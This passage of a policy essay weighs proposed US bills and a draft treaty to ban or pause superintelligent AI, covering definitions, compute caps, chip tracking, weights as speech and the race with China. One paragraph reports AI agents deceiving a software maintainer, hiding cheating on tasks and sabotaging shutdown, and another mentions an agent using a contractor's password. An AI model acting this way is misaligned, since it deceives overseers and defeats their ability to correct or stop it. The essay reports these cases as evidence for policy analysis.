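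Khanna co-sponsored that bill and plans one of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, which relies on news reports, the planned bill would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of federal safeguards is in place. It would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and would punish employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

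Penalties for employees could work where penalties for companies don't, because an engineer facing prison has a strong reason to refuse an order. But without an exception for testing, Khanna's bill could criminalize the work that reveals which models are dangerous. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, both switched off hacking filters to find out what models could do.

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut them down, to report incidents, and to preserve forensic records, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It doesn't limit what anyone may build. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, depending on how serious the incident was. Lieu's office describes this power as covering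 systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", while Crowell & Moring describes it as applying when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would mean the Secretary had to wait for a catastrophe to begin.

In March 2026 Sanders also proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Under the bill, the Energy Department could inspect data centres and issue subpoenas (congress.wiki, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The moratorium would be the easiest of these limits to enforce, because nobody can hide a building site of that size for long. However, companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

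MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (two standard servers) would have to keep the hardware in a registered facility open to monitoring. Members would also ban research that makes training more efficient or otherwise brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing models.

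### Do today's models already qualify?

Sanders and Casar have already narrowed their definition once. Their summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that it covered ordinary chatbots, since they translate, write code and pass professional exams. The definition in the sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains and omits the phrase about easy modification.

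The new wording still doesn't specify whose performance counts as "human performance". Suppose a department lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 70 of them but the best specialist at only five. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if the standard were the average adult, but nowhere near one if it were the best specialist. The list matters as much as the standard, because somebody could add tasks that are easy or hard for machines until the model's share rose above or fell below half.

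The other definition is harder to apply, since no one can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities, some of which the bill names. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to modify their own functions, deceive humans, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Crowell & Moring lists similar abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence itself, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. Stan describes a system's ability to modify its own functions only as a warning sign.

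If one of these traits is enough to make a system illegal, the ban covers products already on sale. British testers saw a Mythos 5 agent invent people to fool a software maintainer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. In 2025, Palisade Research warned OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, that its computer was about to shut down and told it to allow this. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. The sponsors themselves wrote in September that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI.

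Nobody would call the billing agent in the hospital example superintelligent, but it would have shown one of the traits when it used the contractor's password. A department could deal with this by requiring several traits together or setting a minimum level for each. Those choices would determine how much AI the law forbids, and Congress would leave most of them to officials.

The department and its scientific advisers would decide first, but a judge or jury would have the final say in any prosecution. To convict an executive, a jury would have to find that the executive knew of a substantial risk of breaking the law and took it. If the definition were vague, many executives could truthfully say they had thought their model fell outside it. Judges can also refuse to apply a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing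 law because it was too unclear which crimes it covered. The department could reduce this problem by publishing detailed rules before the conduct it wanted to punish.

Khanna's proposed ban needs a similar line. An AI system that fixes a bug in its successor's training code has helped to build a better AI, but so have ordinary tools such as calculators. The worrying case is AI systems choosing the experiments, running them and acting on the results with little human involvement. There is no agreed measure of where ordinary assistance ends. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes as a response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, would have a federal standards body track these capabilities. Representative Pat Harrigan, a co-leader of the bill, wants to understand self-improvement "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". Legislators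 who wrote a ban before that work was done would probably have to guess where to draw the line.

Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would also start with study. It sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure, according to Congress Docket. The Energy Department would test whether such systems could become superintelligent and send Congress a detailed oversight plan within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for leaving even nationalisation as an option.

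### How long a cap on computing power would last

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Governments control those weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a measurable ingredient, but unlike with uranium, the amount needed to produce the same result falls each year.

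If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that now needs *N* operations will stay out of reach under a cap of *C* operations for log(*N*/*C*) / log(*g*) years. With threefold improvement a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will fit under a cap of 10^24 in about 4.2 years. With sixfold improvement, it will take about 2.6 years.

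Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. A hundredfold reduction takes between six and seven halvings, so across that range the cap in the example would last between 2.8 and 7.8 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and others, compared models across many tests and found somewhat faster progress.

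These averages may exaggerate how quickly small training runs catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested the main inventions one by one on small models and explained only a small part of the total gain. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the model, above all the transformer design behind today's chatbots. If this is right, a developer working under a low cap benefits much less from new methods than a frontier company does, and the cap stays effective for longer than the formula suggests.

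Other changes would make a cap on training compute fail sooner. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, or improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that thresholds and chip controls built around one enormous training run would weaken if companies found other routes to better models. He also expected that more companies would then reach the frontier, leaving regulators with more to watch. Capping the compute used for reasoning would mean metering ordinary customers' use of a model, which is much more intrusive.

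Regulators could lower the cap as methods improved. A cap of 10^24 that fell threefold a year would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then forbid work that a university department can do with a few servers. MIRI's treaty is meant to avoid this by banning research that makes training more efficient. That would make the cap last longer, but governments would have to police research as well as chips.

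How serious the problem is depends on what the cap is for. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, and a cap could provide that even if the fast estimate is right. MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations would hold back systems well beyond today's for longer. A capability that now needs 10^28 operations would stay out of reach for about eight years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or five if it improves sixfold. A permanent ban on superintelligence, however, can't rest on a fixed number of operations.

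### Chips, inspectors and models already released

The concentrated supply of advanced AI chips could help governments find large training runs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A handful of governments could therefore require these companies to record where every new chip goes.

Big training runs are also hard to hide. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips and about 40 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could find such a site from its power supply. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and could be done in an office building. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous runs become cheaper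 and harder to find. This is why MIRI proposes registering clusters of more than 16 chips, although 16 chips would need about five years to reach its cap.

Inspectors also need to know what a chip is doing, since the same data centre can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the recorded training produced the snapshots. Somebody would have to build the snapshot feature into the chips or their software and persuade rival governments that it contained no back door.

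Recent chip controls show how tracking can fail. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres and was a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. One way is to time a chip's reply to a signal. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

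None of this helps with models that people have already downloaded. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and, by its own figures, trained the largest version with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the Sanders–Casar threshold. Anyone who kept a copy can run and retrain it. A law could stop companies from publishing stronger models and punish people who distributed illegal ones, but it couldn't recall the copies that people already have.

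The Kill Switch Act also has this problem. A developer can turn off a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy on someone else's computer, whether the user downloaded it legally, a thief stole it or an agent put it there. If the law requires a working shutdown for every copy, it forbids publishing any covered model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it requires a shutdown only on the developer's own machines, it doesn't cover the most dangerous copies.

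### Whether model weights are speech

A developer could invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech to challenge a law that limits what AI systems may be built. In 2000 an appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The case concerned Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. A company that publishes a model's weights could claim the same protection.

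The claim is weaker for weights than for Junger's programs. People can learn from reading source code, but hardly anyone learns anything by reading billions of numbers that no person wrote. Courts also let governments restrict code because of what it does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it. A judge who followed that case would ask whether the law served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary.

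A ban on training a model above some limit would probably do well under this test, since it restricts what companies do with machines. A ban on publishing weights would be more open to challenge. The research restrictions MIRI proposes would be the most vulnerable in the United States, because they could stop a scientist from explaining a better training method in a journal. In a similar case in 1979, the government persuaded a judge to bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

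### The race with China

Trump objects that the United States would lose if it restrained AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September, adding that the country was far ahead of China and would stay ahead (Roll Call). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The longer a pause lasts, the more of its lead over China the United States could lose. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would use up less than half of that lead. The Sanders–Casar pause would probably outlast it, since even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is much smaller than a cabinet department, took a year to open after Congress created it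 in 2010. An American pause would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

A limit that bound both countries would avoid this problem. A government that worries only about coming second would most like to continue while its rival stops. One that also thinks the winner might lose control of its own system may prefer that both stop. Some company leaders have said they would support mutual restraint. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The following month Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

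MIRI's cap would restrict China as well as the United States. By the usual formula for training compute, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model in 2024, three times the proposed limit. But each government would agree to the cap only if it expected to catch the other cheating before the other benefited, and a violation that takes 29,000 chips is much easier to catch in time than one that takes 290.

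Governments are a long way from such an agreement. After Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported, with another exchange due by November. Both could help in an emergency, but neither limits what anyone builds. Khanna had asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Earlier that month, all the members of the G20, which include China, had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators for AI, Forkast reports. Britain is unlikely to lead by example either. ControlAI drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence there, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

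The United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting chip exports, though not consistently. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent (Lau and colleagues). If those 150,000 were H200s, which are about as fast as H100s for training, Tencent could use them to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than three weeks. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

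Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Commerce issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November. Congress may go further in the year-end defence bill. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could no longer buy the most advanced chips or rent time on them from abroad, and the ban would have no end date.

Chip controls can help or hinder a mutual limit. They give the United States something to offer, since China might accept inspections in return for chips. But a permanent ban would remove that offer and give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which American inspectors couldn't monitor. The claim that China would never agree to restraint is hard to assess while the American president promises to encourage superintelligence.

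### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Scientists and governments have held back useful technologies before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk.

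The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members first planned to halve production and later agreed to phase CFCs out entirely. Every member state of the United Nations has joined.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | CFCs, from 1987 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A small field of research laboratories, many with the same public funders | A small number of chemical companies, of which DuPont was the largest | Five to ten American companies, plus their Chinese rivals |
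| Visibility of the activity | Low from outside, but researchers shared materials and published results | High, because production needed factories and the gases stayed in the air | High for the largest training runs, low for small ones and for copied models |
| Available substitutes | Weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories | Other chemicals, some of them still in development | Narrower AI for some tasks, but nothing proven for the rest |

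The pause on recombinant DNA resembles Amodei's pacing more than Sanders's ban. It covered only some experiments, lasted about seven months and ended once scientists had found precautions they trusted, including bacteria so weak that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The scientists also gave up little by waiting. Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, didn't exist until 1976, while frontier developers already have customers and investors who would suffer from a delay. AI researchers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, so after a seven-month pause they might still have no precaution that justified resuming.

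The Montreal Protocol is a more useful model for treaty drafters. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became the better business decision. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch away from CFCs. Sanders's data centre bill borrows part of this approach, since it would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

Banned CFCs were also easier to detect than a secret AI training run would be, because the gases can be measured in the air. In 2018, scientists found from air measurements that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Monitoring stations in other countries had detected the gas without anyone inspecting a factory. To find a secret training run, inspectors would have to depend on chip records,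 electricity use and informants.

The difference in substitutes may matter even more. In 1987 chemical companies didn't have replacements for every use of CFCs, but they knew roughly how to make them. The limits gave them a reason to invest, and people could still buy refrigerators. A limit on frontier AI might likewise push money towards safer designs such as Bengio's Scientist AI. But DuPont needed another gas that would keep food cold, whereas Bengio has to show that a system without goals can do enough of what people want from an agent.
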